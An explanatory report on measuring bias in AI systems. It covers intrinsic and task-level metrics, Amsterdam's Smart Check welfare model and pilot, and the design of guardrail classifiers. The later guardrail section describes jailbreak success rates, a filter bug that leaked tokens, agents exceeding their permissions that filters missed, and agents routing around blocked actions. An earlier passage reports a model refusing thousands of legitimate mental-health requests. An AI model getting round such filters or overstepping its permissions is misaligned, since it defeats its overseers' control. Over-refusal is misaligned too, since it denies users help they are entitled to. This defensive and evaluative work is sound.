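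One of the WEAT lists that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used compares mathematics with the arts, while their coreference test, WinoBias, is about jobs. A model could easily have one stereotype without the other. In reply, Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings but took the words for WEAT from the task's own test data. The correlation with WinoBias rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the standard lists to between 0.83 and 0.91 with the new ones.

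This reply holds for coreference but not for hate speech, where the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 even with matched words. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so associations between single words don't determine whether it is. The coreference test was also a favourable case, because the researchers had made the embeddings differ by changing the associations of those same jobs and pronouns. Even then, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero could produce an F1 gap of about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

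Orgad and Belinkov found the same dependence on matching in a language model. The model predicted people's occupations from their biographies, and the intrinsic score measured how easily a person's gender could be extracted from the model's internal representations. When both scores came from the biographies, r squared was 0.567, so one score accounted for a little over half of the variation in the other. When the researchers computed the intrinsic score on WinoBias sentences instead, r squared fell to 0.025.

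An intrinsic score can predict a task score if it is measured on nearly the same words or data as the task. But a developer who knows the task well enough to choose those words or data can usually test the model on the task itself, which removes the main advantage of the intrinsic score.

Other early results are mixed. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) trained five language models to predict occupations and compared the models' bias on that task with several intrinsic scores. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with task bias, while CrowS-Pairs, a popular set of stereotyped sentence pairs, correlated less strongly, but five models are too few to settle much. More worryingly, trivial changes in wording affected the intrinsic scores. The templates "There is the …" and "The … is there" contain the same words and seem to carry no information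 about gender, yet their scores had a slight negative correlation.

### Does bias from pretraining reach the final task?

Reducing bias in a general language model may not make every product built from it fairer. Developers first train such a model on a huge general collection of text, which is called pretraining, and may then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of a particular task. The "bias transfer hypothesis", named by Ryan Steed and colleagues in 2022, is the theory that stereotypes from pretraining reappear as harmful behaviour on the final task. Their paper, *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reports that reducing intrinsic bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination afterwards in two classification tasks. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained the final disparities better than intrinsic bias did.

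This isn't always true. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that debiasing a model before fine-tuning could reduce bias in tasks such as detecting hate speech and predicting occupations. However, the researchers debiased the model by training it on one or more tasks rather than by adjusting an abstract association score.

These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because they used static embeddings or small models that developers had to fine-tune. Companies now often adapt much larger models just by writing instructions for them. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, studied this kind of adaptation in four open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how much more often each model chose an occupation when the sentence contained "he" rather than "she", first from the probabilities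 it gave to possible continuations and then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. Across 40 occupations, the two measurements correlated at 0.94 or higher. The correlation was sometimes weaker for other characteristics, and was as low as 0.42 for nationality.

The results contradict the idea that bias in the underlying model doesn't matter, but they don't show that intrinsic scores are good predictors in general. Both measurements used the same sentences and the same formula, so they were about as closely matched as possible. A high correlation also shows only that the same occupations still lean male or female, and the size of the bias can change a great deal. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers prompted it without examples, and a developer couldn't have worked out the second figure from the first.

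*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used two measurements that are much less similar. The study tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames that suggest high or ordinary social status. When the models guessed what kind of school or university a person had attended, seven of the eight gave significantly more weight to prestigious ones for people with elite surnames. For Gemini, the difference was 62 percentage points.

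The models then scored 192 invented candidates for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with different surnames but identical qualifications, and the surname made almost no difference to the scores. For five models, including Gemini, the effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three showed no consistent preference for elite names. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was only 0.20, well within what chance would produce.

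With so few models, that correlation is very imprecise. The decisions also showed hardly any unfairness for the association score to predict. But the study shows that a model can have stereotyped associations that don't affect its decisions, at least when it has relevant evidence about the candidate. Sivakumar and colleagues found the most bias in ambiguous sentences, where the model had no such evidence. A plausible explanation is that stereotypes affect a model's output most when it has little other information. If so, developers have more reason to worry about a system that judges people from a few lines of text than about one that receives a full application.

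### Do task-level tests agree with one another?

Because intrinsic scores predict unfair treatment so poorly, nearly all of these researchers recommend testing the model on a task instead. This is better, but the developer must still choose the task, the test data and the measure.

The composition of the test data alone can reverse a result. In the biographies that Orgad and Belinkov used, over 90% of the nurses were women. The model's precision favoured women more in occupations with a larger share of women, with a correlation of 0.71. They then removed records until every occupation in the test set had equal numbers of men and women, and the correlation for the same model became −0.89. The correlation for recall hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.75. Precision, unlike recall, depends on prevalence, so a precision gap partly reflects the composition of the test set.

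Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, compared ten tests of occupational gender bias on the same ten models. Such comparisons matter because buyers increasingly ask which model has the best fairness score, and New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Two of the tests, BBQ and BiasAsker, contain direct questions about stereotypes. Most of the models nearly always gave a neutral answer such as "unknown" or "equal", so these two tests detected little bias.

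The other eight tests all detected some bias, but they produced different rankings of which models were more biased. The researchers measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.07, while random rankings would give 0.12 on average. The direction of the bias also varied between tests. When models had to choose between equal candidates, they usually favoured women, and in a later test of social class they chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. But when they wrote freely, they tended to follow the usual stereotypes.

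Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models in case the tests had disagreed only because the original ten were too similar to rank. With these included, the two halves of several tests ranked the models more similarly, but the different tests still didn't agree with one another. This suggests that they measure different things, though each test had only 12 to 40 items and the comparison could have missed weak agreement.

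The claim that all eight tests detected bias is better supported for some tests than for others. The researchers averaged the size of each model's score and ignored its direction, so random error alone would push the average above zero. This is not a problem for the test in which models described imaginary people, where the average was 0.57, but it makes the average of 0.04 on a set of yes-or-no decisions much less convincing as evidence of bias.

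An earlier comparison, *Bias in Language Models* (2024), reached a similar conclusion about realistic writing. It compared seven models on three short bias tests and three longer tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of users and exercises for people learning English. The model that looked least biased on the short tests was also the least biased on the longer tasks only as often as chance would predict.

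### Scores for individuals and decisions about groups

Even a realistic test can miss unfairness if it measures the model's output but not the decision that follows. Suppose a model rates four applicants from group A at 60 each, and four from group B at 40, 50, 70 and 80. Both groups average 60, so a bias score that compares averages would be zero. But if the employer interviews only the two applicants with the highest ratings, both will be from group B.

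*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) examined this problem with ten language models and two tasks in which only some people could receive a limited resource. Common bias scores did not reliably reflect the gaps in outcomes, including scores that compare the whole distribution of ratings and not just the average.

Making a model choose between people can also bring out preferences that have no effect when it can approve everyone. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) asked five models to play a professor who receives requests for articles, data or a CV. In a pilot, the models received one request at a time and approved all of them, regardless of country. When the models had to choose between two researchers, three large commercial models tended to favour those from the Global South, mostly because they came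 from poorer countries, while two small open-weight models favoured those from the Global North.

The right test format depends on how the system will be used. A forced choice would exaggerate the risk for a professor who can send the article to everybody. But a benefits office that can investigate only a few hundred claims has to choose among them, so testing one claim at a time could miss the problem.

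### Does fairness survive realistic conditions?

Reassuring results from bias tests can be fragile, as a study of hiring shows. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models CVs that differed only in details suggesting the applicant's race or gender, told them not to discriminate, and asked whether to offer an interview. The instructions worked in this simple set-up, which earlier studies had used. For the four open-weight models in the main comparison, interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by less than about 2%.

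The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions against bias, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2% to 11%. Commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet also became biased. Across experiments, the difference in interview rates reached 12% and always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Removing the company's statements about diversity made little difference.

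The effect was also hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding made the racial gap disappear, but the gap came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Their explanations never mentioned race or gender. Testing the simple prompt, or even one realistic prompt, would therefore have given a developer little basis for approving the next one.

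One remedy worked despite these changes. Karvonen and Marks found directions in the open-weight models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and adjusted the activity to a neutral midpoint while the models were running. This kept the gap below 2.5% in every setting. They located the directions using simple artificial examples, but the correction also worked on real CVs and when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. Information from inside a model may therefore be more useful for correcting bias than for forecasting it. However, these tests were also simulations, mostly without detailed job descriptions, and the models are now old.

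Fairness also varies with what people use a model for. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 12 datasets from nine areas of use. Its scoring system, also called HALF, weights each dataset by how badly a biased answer could hurt someone. The weight is 3 for medicine, law, recruitment and mental health, 2 for education, recommendations and translation, and 1 for news summaries and general chatbots. The overall score is the weighted average of the dataset scores, from 0 to 100.

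A good result in one area was a poor guide to results in others. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.87 out of 1 in education but 0.16 in recommendations. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 in recommendations but only 0.10 on one of the mental-health datasets. Accuracy didn't guarantee fairness either. DeepSeek-V3 answered 77.5% of one set of medical questions correctly, but when the researchers added misleading cues to them, its answers changed more than any other model's.

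The weights seem to matter less than Mekky and colleagues suggest. They report that GPT-4.1 comes second without the weights and drops sharply with them, but a plain average of their 12 published dataset scores puts it fifth, as the weighted average does. The individual scores are more informative than either average, but they also need interpretation. On another mental-health dataset, Llama 3.2 3B scored badly largely because it refused more than 6,200 requests, often when a message mentioned a teenager or a minor. That could well be unfair to young people, but it's a different fault from giving them worse advice and would need a different fix.

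Correcting a medical model's bias at one hospital can fail to make it fair at another. In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues studied models that diagnose disease from medical images, including chest X-rays from six datasets around the world. The models used signs of patients' demographic characteristics as shortcuts. Correcting this closed the fairness gaps on data like the training data, but distribution shift affected fairness as well as accuracy, and the models that were fairest on the original data were often not the fairest on images from elsewhere. The models that did best at new sites were often those whose internal representations contained the least demographic information, so in this study an intrinsic measurement was a better guide than the fairness score from the original hospital.

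### Which scores deserve trust, and for what?

WEAT and similar scores describe the associations in a body of text reasonably well, and social scientists can use them for that. They have predicted unfair treatment reliably only where they closely match the task. Yang's result is a promising exception, but it concerns image models and directly measures how much demographic information a model encodes, a very different method from using a list of stereotyped words.

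A task-level score can justify the narrower claim that this model, with this prompt and this mix of people, treats two groups differently. Such a difference is enough reason to investigate or delay a release. A result that shows no gap is weaker evidence, because adding a company description or moving to a new hospital may bring the gap back. No single test has proved reliable for ranking models by fairness. The most defensible test before release uses the product's actual prompt, data and limits on how many people can be selected, and measures the final decisions. The developer should repeat it whenever any of these changes.

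Even that would be a forecast. None of the language-model studies above followed real applicants, patients or claimants to see what happened to them. Karvonen and Marks used real CVs, but no one was applying for a job. Yang and colleagues used real patients' images, but compared the models' answers with recorded diagnoses and did not follow the patients' treatment. Doctors and recruiters can also overrule a model or trust it too much, and testing the model alone does not measure either effect.

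Researchers can measure discrimination in real decisions. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to real employers and found that the name on the CV substantially affected how many called back. The same method could test employers who screen applications with AI, and it would measure the effect of the staff as well as the software. To test more directly whether bias scores predict unfair treatment, a public body can run a model on live cases and compare whom it selects with the results from before release, as Amsterdam did with its benefits model.

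## What happened when Amsterdam corrected a model and tried it on live cases?

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city tested it for bias, corrected it and then used it on real applicants. Unusually, outsiders can follow most of these steps. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that researchers have published comparatively few independent evaluations of systems in use at welfare and employment offices.

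Much of the record comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that asked the city for its code and documents in January 2023. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this required some trust. The city also couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, although the new ones were the same in substance.

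### What the city built

Under the old process, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. Payments might be delayed during an investigation. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a feature written with MIT Technology Review. Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to take over the initial screening from caseworkers, so that the city would investigate fewer people and a larger share of the investigations would be justified. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

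Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate curve for each variable and adds up the results, so officials can see what contributed to a score. It used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model labelled applications "investigation-worthy" if they scored above 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

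The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. The model therefore learned to tell justified from unjustified suspicion among people officials had already chosen to investigate, but it was meant to screen everyone who applied.

### Four ways to count wrong flags

Lighthouse Reports published four measures comparing the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. A "wrong flag" is a false positive, an application the model flagged but officials judged not to need investigation.

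| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flags ÷ everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags ÷ everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ everyone who did not need investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Three of the measures show the model treating non-Dutch applicants worse. The false discovery rate, which is 100% minus precision, shows it treating Dutch applicants worse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate too narrowly focused on efficiency.

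The figures also show what share of each group officials thought worth investigating (the base rate). Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion who did not need investigation. For non-Dutch applicants, that proportion was 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40.3%, so the base rate was about 60%. For Dutch applicants, it was 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53.0%, so the base rate was about 47%. Lighthouse Reports doesn't state which of the city's datasets the figures describe, but base rates this high suggest that they describe files officials had already singled out. The base rates also reflect officials' judgements, which may have been biased.

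The four measures can't all be equal because the base rates differ. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion who did not need investigation. If Amsterdam had made the false positive share equal on these data, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have been about 31% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position (53.0 ÷ 40.3 = 1.31).

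The other three measures can all be equal across the two groups at once. Suppose the model flagged 40% of each group, and a third of the flags in each group were wrong. The false positive share would be 13.3% for both groups, while the false positive rate would be 33% for non-Dutch applicants and 25% for Dutch ones. So the city's chosen measure conflicts with the false positive rate, but not necessarily with the false discovery rate or the share flagged.

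### What the impossibility theorem says

The best-known result of this kind concerns precision, recall and the false positive rate. Alexandra Chouldechova published it in 2017, and it follows from one equation that holds within any group:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [recall ÷ false positive rate]

If two groups have the same recall and false positive rate, the last term is the same for both, so any difference in prevalence must show up in precision. With Amsterdam's base rates, the odds that a flag was right would be about 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. The exact theorem is that when prevalence differs between two groups, a classifier can't have the same precision, recall and false positive rate for both unless it produces no false positives or never catches a real case.

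Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related theorem in 2016 for risk scores, before anyone applies a threshold. The first of their three conditions is calibration within each group, so that 70% of the people in a group who score 0.7 are positive. The second is that people who are actually positive have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who are actually negative do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every case perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if one of those two exceptions is approximately true.

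The two theorems rule out complete equality on certain sets of measures. Press accounts often make a stronger claim that neither theorem implies. Lighthouse Reports, for example, writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". A perfect model would have flagged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the table and 47% of the Dutch ones, which would reduce the gap in the share flagged from 18 points to 13 and the other three gaps to zero. Improving a model can therefore narrow all four gaps at once. However, a developer who can't improve a model's accuracy will often face a trade-off well before reaching the limit set by the theorems.

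### The first test and the correction

The city first tried the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, about the same ratio as in the table. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

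Amsterdam also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few developers do before replacing a human process. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly selecting women and Dutch nationals more often. Without this comparison, the city might have assumed that the model had learned any bias from the caseworkers' past decisions.

The developers then reweighted the training records by Western and non-Western nationality, using the method that Kamiran and Calders describe. This made the false positive shares of the two groups almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed scrutiny. Before the pilot ended, the city claimed in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, a national register of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on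 almost all sensitive characteristics.

The developers had not tried to correct the gap between men and women, and it remained. Reweighting also widened the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the gap in wrong flags between full-time parents and everyone else. The journalists discovered the wider gap for parents later, because the city hadn't checked its model for bias against them. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of narrower groups, such as women with a migration background.

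A committee of benefit recipients and their advocates had objected to the whole project in March 2022. The committee argued that processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but went ahead with the project.

### What the pilot found

In the pilot, a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, although Dutch sources say it started in April. The fullest account of the procedure is by Fatma Çapkurt, a law lecturer at Leiden University and vice-chair of Amsterdam's personal data commission, one of the bodies that approved the project. Çapkurt (2025) explains in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. Staff then used a six-question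 checklist to decide which flagged applications to pass to an enforcement specialist. Applicants could refuse to have the model process their data, but nobody did.

The model flagged 26% of applications, while caseworkers had previously flagged about 7%. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased but were hardly more likely than before to uncover a problem. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

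The pilot was too small to establish this reversal with much confidence. Neither Çapkurt nor Lighthouse Reports' written account gives the number of wrong flags for each sex, but a rough estimate is possible. If half the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong, a 22% difference would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. The 95% confidence interval would run from women being 6% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 58% more likely, so the result would be compatible with no difference. For a gap of this size to be statistically significant by the usual test, nearly four-fifths of the flags would have to be wrong.

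Lighthouse Reports also received results for eight demographic characteristics, and making more comparisons increases the chance that at least one will show a gap by luck alone. The nationality reversal is even harder to judge because the written account calls the gap substantial without giving its size.

### Why might the results have changed?

The model flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases were positive, so it overestimated how often problems occur among ordinary applicants. Suppose that half the training cases but only 7% of live applications needed investigation, and that the two sets were otherwise alike. A live application with a score of 0.56 would then have only about a 9% chance of needing investigation. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix, because the city could have raised the threshold.

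A low threshold doesn't by itself explain why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have overcorrected when the model was used on new applicants, which could explain the change in nationality bias. It is a poor explanation for the change between men and women, because the weights did not target sex and men were still at a disadvantage when the city tested the reweighted model before the pilot. The same model then produced the opposite result on live cases, so something other than the weights must have differed, even if only by chance.

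One possible explanation is that the applicants had changed. The first test used applications from 2021 and early 2022, a period partly under pandemic restrictions, and the people applying in mid-2023 may have had different jobs, savings or housing. None of the published accounts compares the two groups.

The way officials judged the flags could also have affected the measured bias. Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. This may have distorted the training data, and reweighting can't repair wrong labels. It also affects the test results, because a flag counts as wrong only if an official decides it was. In the first test, experts judged flagged files knowing that nothing would happen to the applicant. In the pilot, staff first screened them with a checklist that included whether the model's three most important data points clearly indicated a problem.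 If these procedures had different standards for men and women, the measured bias could change without any change in the model.

The pilot also showed the same bias as the caseworkers had earlier, against women and Dutch nationals. This may be a coincidence, or live applications from these groups may more often have looked irregular but turned out to be in order, whether a caseworker or the model screened them. The published totals aren't detailed enough to tell which explanation is right.

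### What the city concluded, and what it could not know

Amsterdam's own evaluation was more favourable than the journalists' account. It found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive (Openresearch.amsterdam, *Slimme Check*, 2024). Çapkurt reports that the city considered the model more effective than manual selection but could not rule out bias "with certainty". The city and the journalists may disagree about performance because they compared different figures, since the proportion of wrong flags can fall slightly while the number of investigations rises. The published summaries don't give enough detail to confirm this explanation.

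Neither side had a good comparison. The model replaced the caseworkers' first selection during the pilot, so caseworkers didn't independently screen the same 1,582 applications. The city could only compare the model with the caseworkers' earlier record on other applicants, and could not tell whether caseworkers would have wrongly flagged even more women that summer. Randomly assigning applications to the model or to a caseworker would have answered this.

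The city also learned little from the pilot about the cases the model missed. Other staff could still refer unflagged applications for investigation, but nobody systematically investigated a sample of them. The city could calculate its preferred measure, the false positive share, from the flagged cases and the size of each group. Recall and the false positive rate also depend on the true status of people the model did not flag, so any estimates of them would have been much less reliable.

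Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", a stronger description than the city's evaluation supports. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. On the same assumptions as before, the city would have needed about 5,400 applications to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real 22% difference between men and women. Another year at the pilot's pace would probably have provided that many, but it would also have subjected more people to a system that might be discriminating against them.

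Çapkurt objects that no one can rule out bias with certainty, so the city should have asked how much was acceptable and how to minimise it. Amsterdam instead went back to selection by caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

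## How does a guardrail filter work, and how is its threshold chosen?

A guardrail filter scores each message or answer, and the software intervenes when the score passes a threshold. Amsterdam's model worked similarly, scoring each application and flagging everything above 0.56, which proved too low a threshold for ordinary applicants.

### One message through a filtered chatbot

Someone might write to a benefits chatbot, "I started a part-time job in March and never reported it. What should I say?" They may want to correct the omission, or they may want a false explanation for it.

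The input check scores the message before the language model begins its reply. It would probably block a request for a forged payslip, but this message might well get a middling score and go through. An output check then scores the reply, which is often easier to judge because it shows whether the model gave harmless instructions for reporting the job or harmful advice, such as a false start date.

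Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much protection each check added to an Anthropic model. They used a sample of attempts from a contest in which outsiders tried to extract dangerous scientific information. With only the model's own safety training, about 14% of these attempts succeeded. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers were strict prototypes that also blocked a great deal of harmless traffic.

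Most chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it. To allow this, Anthropic's 2025 output classifier produces a new score after every token. Each score estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the software cuts the reply off as soon as a score passes the threshold. The filter also depends on the surrounding software working correctly. During the contest, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

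The delay depends on when the checks run. In *SentGuard*'s (2026) tests, the average reply had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Checking only the finished reply adds 36 milliseconds, but the user sees nothing until the end. Pausing the model after every piece adds 16 × 36, or 576 milliseconds. If the filter checks each piece while the model writes the next one, the only added delay is the 36 milliseconds for the final check, provided the model writes fewer than about 280 tokens a second. With a faster model, the filter falls behind. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a version that holds tokens back briefly before displaying them, so if the filter is slow, the text appears at the filter's pace.

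When a score passes the threshold, the software can block the message, ask the model to rewrite the reply, show a message of support or refer the conversation to a person. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polish filter designed to show crisis helpline details when a message suggests self-harm, because such users "need support, not silence". The filter in *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) has four possible responses: allow, warn, review and refuse. For the message about the part-time job, a link to the reporting form and a warning about false statements would probably help either kind of writer more than a refusal would.

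### Checks before an agent acts

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to edit files or send payments. Some of its actions cannot be undone, so a filter has to check each one before the software carries it out.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the actions instead. The software allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent looks for another route when an action is blocked. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that most paid plans would use this mode by default.

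BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* summarises Anthropic's tests of the filter. The filter wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real requests from inside the company and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone further than it should. With so few of these actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, built a filter that allows an action, blocks it or asks the user. It checks whether material is harmful separately from whether the agent may act, since an investigator can have a good reason to save a phishing email. A complete review took 240 milliseconds on average. In simulated office, banking and travel work, an agent using this filter completed 51 of 64 normal tasks, compared with 57 with a slower language-model judge, though the difference could be due to chance. The experiment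 couldn't show that either filter made the agent safer, because the agent committed no violations even without a filter.

Some harm becomes visible only over several steps. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) therefore describes a filter that runs before an agent delivers its final answer and examines everything the agent has done. The filter can stop the answer but can't restore a deleted file, so it supplements a check on each action.

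### From a written policy to a score

To build a filter, developers first write a policy on what the system may and may not do, then divide it into categories and specific rules. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) created a test for filters by extracting over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules, with the help of language models, from more than 150 official policies in fields such as finance, law and education. Language models then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with safe examples on the same subjects. Such pairs are also useful for training, because a classifier trained only on the harmful examples could learn to flag everything on a subject.

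Anthropic calls its policy a constitution. It lists both permitted content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model writes requests and replies for each category, and software translates and rephrases them for variety. The developers add harmless requests collected from contractors and train the classifier on the whole set. When a new danger appears, they can amend the constitution and generate new examples.

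Wróbel and colleagues trained the Bielik Guard classifier on human ratings instead. More than 1,500 volunteers gave over 60,000 ratings to 6,885 Polish texts, using five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The label for each category is the percentage of volunteers who put the text in it, so a text that 66% of them called hateful has a different label from one that all of them called hateful.

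To score a text, a classifier of this kind first converts it into a list of numbers. It then works like logistic regression, turning a weighted sum of those numbers, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Bielik Guard gives a text one score for each of five categories and normally flags it if any score passes 0.5. A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of harm. Kang and colleagues point out that there is no clear evidence that language-model filters' scores are calibrated probabilities.

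### Fixed classifiers and filters that read the policy

A fixed classifier learns the policy from labelled examples, without being given the policy itself. It can be very small. The 0.1B version of Bielik Guard has 124 million parameters, less than 2% as many as the models in the Deep Ignorance experiments. But changing the policy usually requires new labels and more training.

A policy-reading filter is a language model that receives the policy along with each text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such open-weight models, which return a verdict and their reasoning. A developer can edit the policy and test the new version immediately. OpenAI recommends this approach when harms are new or changing fast, the subject needs subtle distinctions, examples are scarce, or speed matters less. It says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still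 be more accurate.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports test results for the two open models. In the hardest test, the models applied several policies to each text, and a result counted only if every verdict was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, while OpenAI's internal version scored 52.2%. On a public set of moderation examples, both open models had an F1 score of 82.9%, so the extra size brought little benefit.

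A filter that accepts a new policy may also fail to apply it. Hu and colleagues shortened the time a rule allowed data to be kept from 90 days to 30. One of Jev-Guard's two outputs still rated all six affected actions as compliant, although the other changed correctly. A developer therefore has to retest the filter after editing its policy, just as after retraining a classifier.

Many filters write out their reasons before giving a verdict, which takes time. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that most filters that answered directly took between 29 and 74 milliseconds per text, while the three sizes of GuardReasoner, which reasons in words first, took between 425 and 792. The slower method had no clear advantage in accuracy. The largest GuardReasoner had an average F1 score of 84.0%, while Qwen3Guard, a direct filter half its size, scored between 82.9% and 84.5%, depending on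 how the researchers treated its middle label, "controversial". The largest version of the paper's own filter, which reasons in internal numbers instead of words, scored 84.9% and took 57 milliseconds.

### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier check

A cascade combines a cheap check on all traffic with a costly check on suspicious cases. Its average cost is:

cost = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

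*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used this idea to replace its 2025 filters. In the paper's first cascade, the initial classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed roughly 10% of traffic on to it. If the second check uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first check accounts for over three-quarters of that.

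A linear probe then replaced the initial classifier. It calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot's model already produces as it writes, so it takes almost no extra compute. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, so total compute fell to around 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure. For this traffic, the final score combines the results of the probe and the second classifier, which helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

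| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of traffic refused | Serious weaknesses that testers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that examines the request and reply together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
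| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

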